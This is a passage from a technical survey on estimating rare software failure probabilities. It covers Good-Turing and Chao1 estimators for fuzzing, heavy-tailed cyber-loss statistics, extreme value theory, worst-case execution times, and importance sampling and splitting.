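Residual risk is the probability that the next generated input triggers a failure that testing has not yet found. Böhme uses the discovery probability as a ceiling on this risk. To justify the ceiling, he labels each input with both its path and whether the program failed. If no failure has occurred so far, any failing input would receive a new label and count as a discovery, even if it followed a path already seen. The residual risk therefore cannot exceed the discovery probability. In the example, the estimated ceiling is 4 × 10^-6.

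The argument holds only if the fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed distribution, the program responds the same way each time it receives the same input, and the checking tool detects the failure. It does not cover inputs that the fuzzer cannot generate.

Even then, f₁/n only estimates the upper bound on the risk and can fall below the true risk. Suppose a program has one normal path and crashes on one input in a billion. After ten million inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly seen only the normal path, so there are no singletons and the estimate is wrongly zero. Naive sampling also gives zero. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) avoids a zero estimate by setting f₁ to one when there are no singletons.

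Under the same assumptions, the 3/n bound is usually tighter than the Good-Turing ceiling. If ten million independent inputs produce no failures, the failure probability under fuzzing is at most 3 × 10^-7 at 95% confidence, which is 13 times lower than the Good-Turing ceiling. The Good-Turing figure is lower only when there are fewer than three singletons, and with so few it is very imprecise. The Good-Turing figure is more useful for judging whether further testing is likely to reveal anything.

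### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme's 2018 paper treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each behaviour as a species. Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species a survey missed, and they rely on the rare ones, because common species reveal almost nothing about those still unseen. One of their formulas, Chao1, estimates the total number of species from the number found, S, the singletons, f₁, and the species seen exactly twice, f₂. For large samples it is

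S + f₁² / (2f₂)

After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once (singletons) and 70 had occurred twice. The discovery probability was therefore about 7 × 10^-6, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 singletons remained and the discovery probability was 8 × 10^-7. After a week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high.

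Böhme then tested the method on six open-source programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. For four programs, the average estimate of the total number of paths came within 10% of the benchmark in the first 12 hours. The other two, openssl and libxml2, took 48 hours. Because nobody knew the true totals, the benchmark was each run's own estimate at 100 hours. The error therefore had to shrink as the run approached 100 hours, which makes these results look better than they are.

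The method was less accurate in a longer test on libxml2. At 48 hours, the average run had found 6,672 paths, an estimated 67% of the total, which implies about 9,900 paths. By 800 hours, the average run had found 10,846, more than the estimated total. Chao1 is designed to give a lower bound when rare species differ widely in how rare they are, as libxml2's rare paths appear to.

### Counting inputs instead of code

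Many fuzzers record which blocks of code an input runs, and one input may run hundreds of new blocks. Dividing the number of singleton blocks (those run by exactly one input) by the number of inputs estimates the expected number of new blocks per input, which can be far higher than the probability of finding any. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program whose 100th input enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of singleton blocks jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

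Their remedy is to divide the number of inputs that contain at least one singleton block by n. This raises the estimate in the example from 0.02 to 0.03. To test it, they ran a modified fuzzer, which did not learn from its results, on eight real programs, 20 times each, for 24 hours. They then let it run until it had doubled the number of inputs, and counted how many of the additional inputs reached new code.

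A 24-hour run on Freetype2, a font library, produced 425 singleton blocks, spread over only 59 inputs. Of the next n inputs, 58 reached new code. Across the eight programs, the median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of the Good-Turing error. This difference affects when a tester can decide to stop. For the database Sqlite3, the discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after almost six hours.

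Both estimates are still loose upper bounds on residual risk, because most new code contains no fault. On four programs with real bugs, the average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the actual risk for Good-Turing, and between 39 and 348 times for the new estimate. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but an engineer could not use either estimate to measure the failure probability.

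### Adaptive bias

Most popular fuzzers, including AFL in its normal mode, break the assumption of a fixed distribution by design. When an altered file reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and starts altering it too, which is a simple form of guided search. Programmers call this greybox fuzzing, as opposed to blackbox fuzzing, which ignores what happens inside the program.

Suppose a program reads past the start of a file only if the file begins with a particular marker. Random changes almost never produce the marker, so the fuzzer exhausts everything it can reach without the marker. Singletons become scarce and the estimated risk falls. Then one input happens to contain the marker, the fuzzer saves it, and its variants reach code that was almost unreachable before. In one of Böhme's ten runs on libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths settled at around 2,000, then suddenly rose to 2,500 after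 about 65 hours.

Because of this adaptive bias, the chance of finding a particular fault rises during a run, but the Good-Turing estimate still reflects earlier inputs that were less likely to find it. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that blackbox estimators substantially understate the risk as a result. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

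Their paper proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts only singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved one or a few files. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved file and averages them, weighting each by how often the fuzzer chooses that file. Mean Local did best in the 2021 experiments, which used six programs that had not crashed in their first billion inputs.

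Lee and Böhme tested both again on those six programs and two more, with 20 runs of 24 hours on each. On average, Reset's estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600. Mean Local's were too high by a factor of about 70, partly because every newly saved file starts with a very high provisional estimate. Counting inputs instead of blocks reduced that factor to about 33, but it ranged from roughly 2 for Sqlite3 to nearly 700 for Jsoncpp. The available estimates can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the kind of fuzzing that engineers use most.

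### The exponential cost of discovery

If a fuzzer has stopped finding faults, an engineer might try adding machines. Böhme and Falk studied the effect of this, using more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 programs. They fuzzed 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service in four 6-hour runs each, and 25 programs with known vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit) in 20 6-hour runs each. They fuzzed six more programs in ten 96-hour runs each, except for libxml2, which they fuzzed for 90 days.

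Extra machines find known vulnerabilities proportionally faster, so twice as many machines take half the time. To find more vulnerabilities in the same time, each equal increase in the number found requires multiplying the number of machines by the same factor. In the set with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating the number found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The fit was weaker for some measures of code coverage, falling to 73% in one program.

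Suppose one fault appears once in a million inputs, another once in ten million, another once in a hundred million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in inputs then reveals about one more fault. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing, then finds five critical bugs with 2.5 million machines and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

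Böhme and Falk simulated the machines by recording ordinary runs and dividing the times by the number of machines. This assumes that coordinating the machines adds no overhead, so real machines would do worse. The figure of 250 million machines is also extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which multiplied the speed by much smaller factors.

If the rule holds and the number of behaviours found grows as a + b · ln n, the chance that the next input finds another is the slope of that curve, b/n. Reducing that chance tenfold then takes ten times as many inputs. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance is the number of singletons divided by n, so the number of singletons stays near b. Lee and Böhme's run on Freetype2 fits this pattern, as the number of inputs containing singletons stayed between 51 and 71 each time they reported it, from the first minute to the last hour. In a run on Libpng,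 an image library, it fell from 44 to 6, which suggests that the fuzzer was running out of code it could reach.

### Reaching a particular piece of code

A tester may worry about one place in the program, such as the line that shuts the system down. If no test has reached that line, the 3/n bound puts an upper limit on the probability of reaching it but doesn't use the program's structure. Alternatively, symbolic execution can work out the conditions an input must meet to get there, and a model counter can then calculate how many inputs meet them. Lee and Böhme warn that this may not scale to large programs. In earlier work, they used statistics from test runs to estimate the probability of reaching specific states that no test had reached.

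A related problem is estimating how much of the code a fuzzer could ever reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that an efficient and exact answer would solve the general problem of software verification, so testers must rely on estimates. Adaptive bias distorts these estimates too. Researchers have proposed that the distortion is smallest when as many behaviours have been seen exactly once as exactly twice, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that a lack of known true totals had hindered rigorous tests of this idea.

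### Fuzzing and real use

The main objection to using these estimates for reliability is that a fuzzer does not sample the operational profile. Most of its files are damaged in ways that no camera or word processor would produce. If g(x) is the probability that the fuzzer generates input x, and q and f are the same as in the formula for p, the two failure probabilities are

Σ g(x) · f(x) under fuzzing, and Σ q(x) · f(x) in use

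The same faults can therefore produce very different probabilities of failure in use and under fuzzing. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as under fuzzing, the probability of failure in use is at most c times the probability under fuzzing. In practice nobody knows c, and no finite c exists if users can supply a failing input that the fuzzer never generates. This can easily happen because many fuzzers limit the size of their inputs and never vary the operating system or the date.

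Böhme replies that the mathematics works for any fixed distribution, including the operational profile, so a tester who can generate realistic inputs can get an estimate that applies to real use. This is correct, but using realistic inputs gives up most of the advantage of fuzzing, which is that it produces unusual inputs with little effort, and it requires the tester to know the profile. An operator with good records could avoid the second problem by estimating how often real traffic will make the program do something new, applying the Good-Turing formula to the inputs its system has already received.

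For security, the operational profile may be the wrong standard, because an attacker deliberately looks for failing inputs, however rare they are in ordinary use. The attacker may well use a fuzzer. If it is the same fuzzer the defender used, with the same starting files, the residual risk under fuzzing is the chance per input that the attacker finds a failure the defender missed.

Attackers can also find bugs by methods other than fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which critical bugs survived years of continuous testing by OSS-Fuzz. One was GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops. In December 2024, a researcher auditing it found 29 new vulnerabilities.

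## Heavy tails and extreme value theory

The methods so far record only whether a test failed or produced a behaviour not seen before. Engineers can also measure quantities such as the length of an outage, the time a request takes, or the number of personal records exposed in a data breach. With thousands of moderately bad values, they can use extreme value theory to try to estimate how often a far worse one will occur. The estimate depends mainly on how quickly values become rarer as they get larger.

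### Heavy tails and power laws

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) explains that the average describes human height well but city size poorly. An adult male American is about 180 cm tall on average, and even the most extreme men differ from this by only about a factor of two. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, but New York had 8 million, about a thousand times as many.

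City sizes have a heavy tail, which means that extreme values become rarer more slowly than in an exponential distribution. Suppose outage lengths are exponential and one outage in a thousand exceeds an hour. Then one in a million exceeds two hours, and one in a billion exceeds three. The best-known heavy tail is the power law. Among values above some minimum u, the chance of exceeding x is

(u / x)^α

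In a power-law tail with exponent α, doubling a threshold always divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α. If α is 1 and one outage in 1,000 lasts more than an hour, then one in 2,000 lasts more than two hours and one in 3,000 lasts more than three. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

### Why past averages mislead

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated α at about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach. With that value, breaches ten times larger are only five times rarer. Breaches of 10 million to 100 million records therefore add twice as much to the average as breaches of 1 million to 10 million, and each further tenfold increase in size doubles the contribution again. The sum grows without limit, so the mean is infinite, as it is whenever α is 1 or less. The variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less, and the usual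 margins of error for an average then no longer apply.

Real losses are finite because the number of records that can be stolen is limited. In practice, an infinite mean in the model indicates that the average of past losses will keep jumping upwards as more breaches are recorded. Maillart and Sornette show that total losses grow in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 1/α. With α at 0.7, doubling the number of breaches multiplies the total loss by about 2.7.

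A few events dominate such totals. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) give the expected size of the largest event as (1 − α)/α times the sum of all the others. This is 43% of that sum when α is 0.7 and 100% when it is 0.5. Below 0.5, the largest event should be larger than all the others combined.

A terrible year usually consists of many fairly bad days when losses have light tails, but usually contains one enormous loss when they have heavy tails. Under heavy tails, several quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the next will be quiet. Rhee (2019), in *Understanding Rare But Catastrophic Events*, counts network delays, financial losses and large blackouts among the heavy-tailed cases, and notes that much of the existing theory covers only extremes that come from a single big jump.

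### Two limit theorems

The central limit theorem explains why averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of how the individual values are distributed. Extreme value theory has a similar theorem for maxima. Suppose an engineer notes the longest response time in each day, and the individual times are independent draws from one distribution. If the daily maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, settle into any stable pattern as the number of requests per day grows, that pattern must have the form

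P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The number ξ (xi) is called the shape parameter, and its sign determines which of three families a distribution belongs to. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

| Shape ξ | Family | Tail of the individual values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Fréchet | Power law | Pareto, Cauchy |
| 0 | Gumbel | Thinner than any power law | Normal, exponential, lognormal |
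| Below 0 | Weibull | Stops at a finite maximum | Uniform, beta |

The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed but has a shape parameter of 0, so a value of 0 does not guarantee mild extremes.

Daily maxima waste data, because a day with five terrible delays contributes only one. Another theorem, which Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved, makes use of every value above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the excess over u tends towards the generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

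P(X above u + y, given X above u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is 0, this becomes e^(−y/σ). The shape parameter ξ is the same as for the maxima. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

The scale σ is in the same units as the data and sets the typical size of an excess. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), provided ξ is below 1. Raising the threshold by d adds ξd to the scale, so when ξ is positive, the longer an outage has already lasted, the longer it will continue on average. With a threshold of 100 minutes and a scale of 50 minutes, if ξ is 0.5, an outage that has lasted 100 minutes will last another 100 on average, and one that has lasted 1,000 minutes will last another 1,000. If ξ is 0, both will last another 50 minutes on average.

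### How much depends on the shape

To get the overall chance of an extreme value, engineers multiply the generalized Pareto probability by the chance of exceeding u in the first place. Suppose 1% of a company's outages exceed 100 minutes and σ is 50. The chance that an outage exceeds 1,000 minutes is then

0.01 · (1 + 18ξ)^(−1/ξ)

because the excess of 900 minutes is 18 times the scale.

| Shape ξ | Chance of exceeding 200 minutes | 500 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
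|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 4.0 × 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 3.4 × 10^-6 | 1.5 × 10^-10 |

The three shapes give probabilities that differ by less than a factor of two at 200 minutes, where the company has plenty of data, but by a factor of more than 600,000 at 1,000 minutes. For a company with 1,000 outages a year, an outage that long would occur about once in 10 years, once in 92 years or once in 6.6 million years, depending on the shape. With a shape of −0.1 it could never occur, because no outage could exceed 600 minutes.

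The data would rarely show which shape is right. Even if the generalized Pareto distribution fits perfectly, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. This company would need ten years to record 100 outages of more than 100 minutes. If its estimate of ξ from those outages were 0.25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.5, which covers every value of ξ in the table.

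### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary values that the generalized Pareto distribution does not describe, while a high one leaves too few values for a stable estimate. No rule determines the best threshold, but engineers can use several diagnostics to choose one.

One way to choose the threshold is to plot the average excess over it against the threshold itself. Where the generalized Pareto distribution fits, the plot is a straight line that rises if ξ is positive, stays flat if ξ is 0 and falls if ξ is negative. An engineer picks a threshold near the point where the plot becomes straight. This method fails when ξ is 1 or more, because the average excess is then infinite. Another way is to estimate the parameters at many thresholds and take the lowest one at which the estimates become stable, as Wheatley and colleagues did for data breaches.

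In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) chose, for each type of cyber loss, the lowest threshold at which a formal test did not reject the generalized Pareto distribution. This rule is weak when there are few data, because the test then rarely rejects any distribution. For configuration and implementation errors, the rule kept all 57 losses, including the small ones.

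Dependence between observations is also a problem. Slow responses come in bursts when a server is overloaded, so fifty of them may amount to one event. A common remedy is to keep only the slowest response from each burst.

An analyst can also judge a fitted model by its forecasts, as *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) does for cyber losses. In a well-calibrated model, losses with a forecast chance of 5% occur about 5% of the time. This check is useful for moderately rare losses, but nobody can observe enough events to check a forecast chance of one in a million.

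### Testing a claimed power law

For many years, researchers claimed a power law whenever their data fell roughly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They recommend three steps instead:

1. Estimate the minimum u and the exponent α. For a given u, the best estimate of α is n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u), where n is the number of values above u. Its standard error is about α/√n. The best u is the one that brings the fitted curve closest to the data.
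2. Generate about 2,500 artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each in the same way. If no more than 10% of them lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution, by calculating how probable each makes the data and whether the difference could be due to chance.

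Clauset and colleagues applied these steps to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seven, including those for earthquakes and wildfires, clearly did not fit a power law. Of the 17 that passed, only the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* convincingly supported one, because some alternative remained plausible for the others. The test could not confidently exclude even an exponential distribution for the sizes of electrical blackouts, and it ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets.

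Which curve is right may not matter for describing the data, but it matters for extrapolation, because curves that agree over the observed range can give enormously different probabilities beyond it.

### Data breaches and cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette studied 956 data breaches from 2000 to 2008, most of them in the United States. The largest exposed more than 90 million records at the retailer TJX. Above about 70,000 records, a power law with an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 described the sizes well, and a more flexible curve did not fit significantly better. The power law did not fit smaller breaches, probably because the database was missing many of them.

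Wheatley and colleagues studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, reported worldwide between 2007 and 2015. These made up less than a tenth of all the breaches but about 99% of the lost records. The estimated tail exponent α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They also fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the sizes, using the 50 or so breaches above 5.4 million records. The estimated shape parameter was clearly negative, which implies a maximum breach size. They put this maximum at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years.

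The estimated maximum proved far too low. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) included a breach of 3 billion records, 15 times the earlier maximum and more than all 619 breaches in the 2015 study combined. The breach happened at Yahoo in 2013, but the company disclosed its full size only in 2017, so the maximum was already wrong when the 2015 study proposed it. The 2015 study had warned of this possibility, noting that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion people and that the largest events may belong to a separate class, which Sornette calls dragon-kings.

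The 2019 study estimated α at 0.3 to 0.4 for recent hacks. A power law with an upper limit fitted significantly better than a pure power law and about as well as a lognormal distribution. The study's forecast for American hacks in the second half of 2018, which assumed a limit of 10 billion records per breach, had a median of 0.5 billion records and a mean of 1.6 billion, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. Even a forecast this wide is useful to an insurer, who needs to know that the bad case is more than ten times the typical one. Wheatley and colleagues found that the tail had become heavier, but Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest had argued in 2016 that it had not.

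Financial losses have equally heavy tails. Malavasi and colleagues analysed 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020. These were less than 3% of the events in their database, because most companies had not published a loss figure.

| Type of loss | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and implementation errors | 57 | $0.82 million | $18.8 million |
| Processing errors | 39 | $2.6 million | $86.4 million |
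| Malicious data breaches | 719 | $0.53 million | $24.9 million |
| Network or website disruption | 159 | $0.18 million | $21.2 million |

The two kinds of error are the closest to ordinary software failure, and their means are 23 and 33 times their medians. Malavasi and colleagues concluded that most types of cyber loss have an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews earlier studies that put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

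The evidence for an infinite mean is often weaker than such estimates suggest. In a study of more than 40,000 operational losses at banks, the estimated α was below 1 in six of eight business lines, but significantly below 1 in only two. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real data set comes from an infinite-mean distribution. Analysts can make the mean finite by truncating the tail, but the result then depends heavily on the cutoff. The Yahoo breach shows how easily they can set the cutoff too low.

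### Worst-case execution times

The software that controls a car's brakes must produce the right answer before a deadline. Engineers therefore need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run on its processor. The traditional method calculates a safe upper limit from the code and a model of the processor. This is difficult on modern processors, because the time an instruction takes depends on what is in the cache, the processor's fast memory. The calculated limit may be so far above the true worst case that engineers have to buy a much faster processor than they need.

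*Statistical Analysis of WCET for Scheduling* (Edgar and Burns, 2001) proposed using extreme value theory to estimate a program's worst-case execution time (WCET). Engineers run the program many times, fit an extreme value distribution to the longest times and calculate the time that a run exceeds with a given probability, such as 10^-9. Many use the Gumbel distribution, which has a shape parameter of 0 and no upper limit. A program that always finishes has a finite maximum execution time, so the Gumbel distribution should usually overestimate extreme times.

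The method needs independent measurements, but one run leaves data in the cache that speeds up the next. Some researchers have designed processors that place data in the cache at random, so that execution times behave more like independent draws. This does not help if the tests miss the slowest path through the code. Suppose a program normally takes 2 to 3 milliseconds but needs 8 when two sensors disagree. If the sensors agree in every test, a curve fitted to the results might give 8 milliseconds a probability of 10^-15, when the true probability is the chance that the sensors disagree.

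### Threshold extrapolation against naive sampling

Simulation can test the method fairly because the experimenter can choose a problem with a known answer. *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction* (Bai, Lam and Engelke, 2022), a Winter Simulation Conference paper, compared threshold extrapolation with naive sampling. Both methods used the same million simulated values, and the researchers repeated each experiment up to 1,000 times.

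In the simplest experiment, each value was the average of ten random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The task was to estimate the chance that this average exceeds 1.5 (true value 1.05 × 10^-6) and the chance that it exceeds 2 (true value 1.27 × 10^-10).

| Method | Mean estimate (true value 1.05 × 10^-6) | Standard deviation | Mean estimate (true value 1.27 × 10^-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
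| Naive sampling | 1.13 × 10^-6 | 1.05 × 10^-6 | 0 |
| Extrapolation from the top 1% | 0.59 × 10^-6 | 0.27 × 10^-6 | 0.006 × 10^-10 |
| Extrapolation from the top 0.1% | 1.01 × 10^-6 | 0.61 × 10^-6 | 5.7 × 10^-10 |
| Extrapolation from the top 0.01% | 1.00 × 10^-6 | 0.75 × 10^-6 | 53 × 10^-10 |

The table shows the trade-off in choosing a threshold for the one-in-a-million event. The lowest threshold gave steady estimates that were about 44% too low on average, and the highest gave estimates that were right on average but more scattered. The middle threshold worked best. Naive sampling would have needed 2.8 million values to match its accuracy, and more than 30% of the naive estimates were exactly zero.

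For the far rarer event, naive sampling returned zero every time, and extrapolation also failed. With the middle threshold, the average estimate was more than four times too high, while the median was about 70 times too low. The fitted curves were accurate just above the threshold but diverged from each other farther out.

The method worked better on heavy tails. With random numbers from a power law with an α of 1.5, naive sampling would have needed 25 million values to match its accuracy on a one-in-ten-million event. But all the successes were for events with probabilities of about 10^-7 to 10^-6, estimated from a million values. Extrapolation made better use of the data near the limit of what the simulation could observe and reached perhaps ten times further, but not thousands of times. Bai and colleagues recommend it as a supplement when more specialised simulation methods are not available,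 since it adds almost no work once the simulations have run.

In one experiment, Bai and colleagues tested software that makes a yes-or-no decision. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, added random noise to an image and estimated how often the network would change its answer. The network scores each possible digit and picks the one with the highest score, so they measured the gap between the correct digit's score and the best wrong one, and extrapolated to the point where the gap closes. The true probability was about 1.1 × 10^-6. Extrapolation gave 1.03 × 10^-6 on average, and its estimates had a little over half the scatter of those from naive sampling.

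### Failures that have no scale

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that software fails because of specific combinations of events, "rather than from excessive levels of some identifiable stress factor". This objection casts doubt on all such extrapolation. A bridge bends further as the load on it grows, so measurements under moderate loads are informative about heavy ones. A program, however, can handle one input perfectly and crash on another that differs by a single character.

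The UK flight-plan failure of 2023 fits this description. The system would have processed a plan that met all but one of the conditions for failure as smoothly as a plan that met none, so earlier plans produced no worsening trend to extrapolate. Counting the conditions each plan met would have required knowing what they were, and an engineer who knew that could have fixed the fault instead.

The objection is much weaker when failure means crossing a known point on a measurable scale.

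| Quantity | Point of failure | What could make extrapolation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | The deadline | A slow route through the code that no test took |
| Load or memory use | The system's capacity | A surge with a new cause, such as thousands of programs retrying at once |
| Money or records lost | The most an organisation can bear | Larger stores of data, or a new kind of attack |
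| Distance between two vehicles | Zero | Crashes whose causes differ from those of near misses |
| A single fatal input | None | There is no scale to extrapolate along |

Even for the first four quantities, extreme value theory works only if the extreme values arise in the same way as the moderate ones. For example, a request may never return if two parts of a program each wait for the other to finish, and the ordinary spread of response times can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Distances between vehicles are a promising case, and traffic researchers already use near misses to estimate crash rates.

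Some failures that seem yes-or-no can be measured on a scale, as the scores in the digit experiment show. A score function measures how close a run came to failure, and it is useful for extrapolation only if it changes gradually as failure approaches. Unlike most conventional programs, language models produce a probability for every word they might write, and researchers may be able to use these probabilities to extrapolate to rare harmful answers.

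The objection also applies more to whether a failure happens than to how much damage it does. Insurers usually estimate the two separately, by counting how many losses occur in a year and fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to their sizes. An operator could do the same for outages. NATS lost automatic processing for almost six hours. Records of many earlier outages might have helped it estimate the chance of a stoppage that long, but they could not have helped it estimate the chance that an airline would file a flight plan that included both Devil's Lake and Deauville.

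## Simulating rare failures: importance sampling and splitting

In threshold extrapolation, engineers run a system under ordinary conditions and extend a curve beyond the results. Engineers who control a simulator's inputs can instead make failures common and then correct the estimate to compensate. Importance sampling does this by drawing the inputs from a different distribution, while splitting keeps the original distribution and copies the runs that come closest to failure.

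### Importance sampling

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a proposal distribution, q, under which failures are common, and draw N inputs from it.
2. Run the system on each input.
3. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the input x under the operational profile and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. Give each success a weight of zero.
4. Average the N weights.

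In this notation q is the proposal and no longer the operational profile. If the proposal makes an input a thousand times as likely as it is in real use, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The expected result is

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) · f(x)

which is the failure probability p. This holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every failing input.

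Suppose the load on a system follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails when the load exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.9 × 10^-7, or about one in 3.5 million, so a thousand naive draws would almost certainly contain no failure. Take as the proposal a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 5. Half the draws now exceed 5. The weight is the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves, which simplifies to e^(12.5 − 5x). Five draws might look like this:

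| Draw | Failure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | No | 0 |
| 5.1 | Yes | 2.3 × 10^-6 |
| 3.9 | No | 0 |
| 5.6 | Yes | 1.9 × 10^-7 |
| 6.3 | Yes | 5.6 × 10^-9 |

Their average is 4.9 × 10^-7, which is already the right order of magnitude. With 1,000 draws the relative error is about 7.5%. Naive sampling would need roughly 610 million draws to match that.

### A proposal that misses a failure region

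Suppose the same system also fails when the load falls below −4. This has a probability of 3.2 × 10^-5, so the second region contains 99% of the total failure probability, but a draw from the proposal lands there only about once in 10^19 attempts. A thousand draws will still average about 2.9 × 10^-7, which is 110 times too low, and the calculated error will still be about 7.5%. More draws will reduce the calculated error without correcting the estimate. In theory the method is still right on average, because a draw just below −4 would have a weight of more than 10^14, but no such draw will occur in practice.

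A common precaution is a defensive mixture, in which a fraction α of the draws comes from the chosen proposal and the rest from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With α at one half, the largest possible weight is 2, but only about one draw in 63,000 reaches the neglected region, so an engineer who makes a thousand draws will probably still miss it.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the cap on the weights to derive a guarantee for a finite number of runs. Let m be the average weight, V the variance of the weights and W the cap. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

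m + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

They tried it on a car that must brake to avoid the vehicle ahead. A simplified model, which assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, had marked a set of starting conditions as safe. In simulations with gentler braking of 3 metres per second squared, 0.845% of them led to a collision. The gap between the new bound and this figure shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the standard bound from naive samples shrank in proportion to 1/√N. The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft with a twelve-dimensional state, where the model used to locate failures had missed some of them. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from naive sampling and a reference value of 1.37%.

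The formula is less attractive for failures that happen much less than 1% of the time. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/N, almost three times the 3/n bound that an engineer gets from the same number of naive runs without a failure. The formula has to allow for an undiscovered failure with the maximum weight, so an engineer who needs a guarantee loses much of the speed of importance sampling.

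### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal is the operational profile restricted to the inputs that fail. Every draw would then be a failure with a weight of exactly p, and a single run would give the answer. Constructing this proposal requires knowing p and every failing input already. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest approximation within a convenient family, such as normal distributions, and it does so in rounds:

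1. Draw a batch from the current proposal and score each run by how close it came to failure.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst runs pass, for example the worst 10%.
3. Fit a new proposal to those runs, weighting each by p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches real failure, then draw a final batch and estimate p from it.

In the normal example, only the mean changes, starting from 0. The top 10% of a large first batch lies above 1.28 and averages 1.75, so the second proposal has a mean of 1.75. The next two thresholds are 3.04 and 4.60, which move the mean to 3.32 and then 4.80. In the fourth round more than 10% of the draws exceed 5, so the threshold stops at 5 and the mean becomes 5.19. This is almost the same proposal as the one chosen by hand, but finding it required no advance knowledge of where failures occur.

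It would also have missed the failures below −4. If the score measures how far the load lies above zero, the first round keeps only high loads, and each later round moves the proposal further from those failures.

### Splitting

Splitting writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If a run must pass K thresholds on the way to failure, then

p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_K

where each factor is the chance of passing one threshold given that the run has passed the previous one. The algorithm estimates the factors in turn:

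1. Run M copies of the system on inputs from the operational profile and score each one.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed fraction of the copies exceeds, such as a tenth, and record the fraction.
3. Discard the other copies and duplicate the survivors until there are M again.
4. Perturb the duplicates so that they differ, but let none fall back below the threshold.
5. Score the new copies, raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches failure. Then multiply the recorded fractions.

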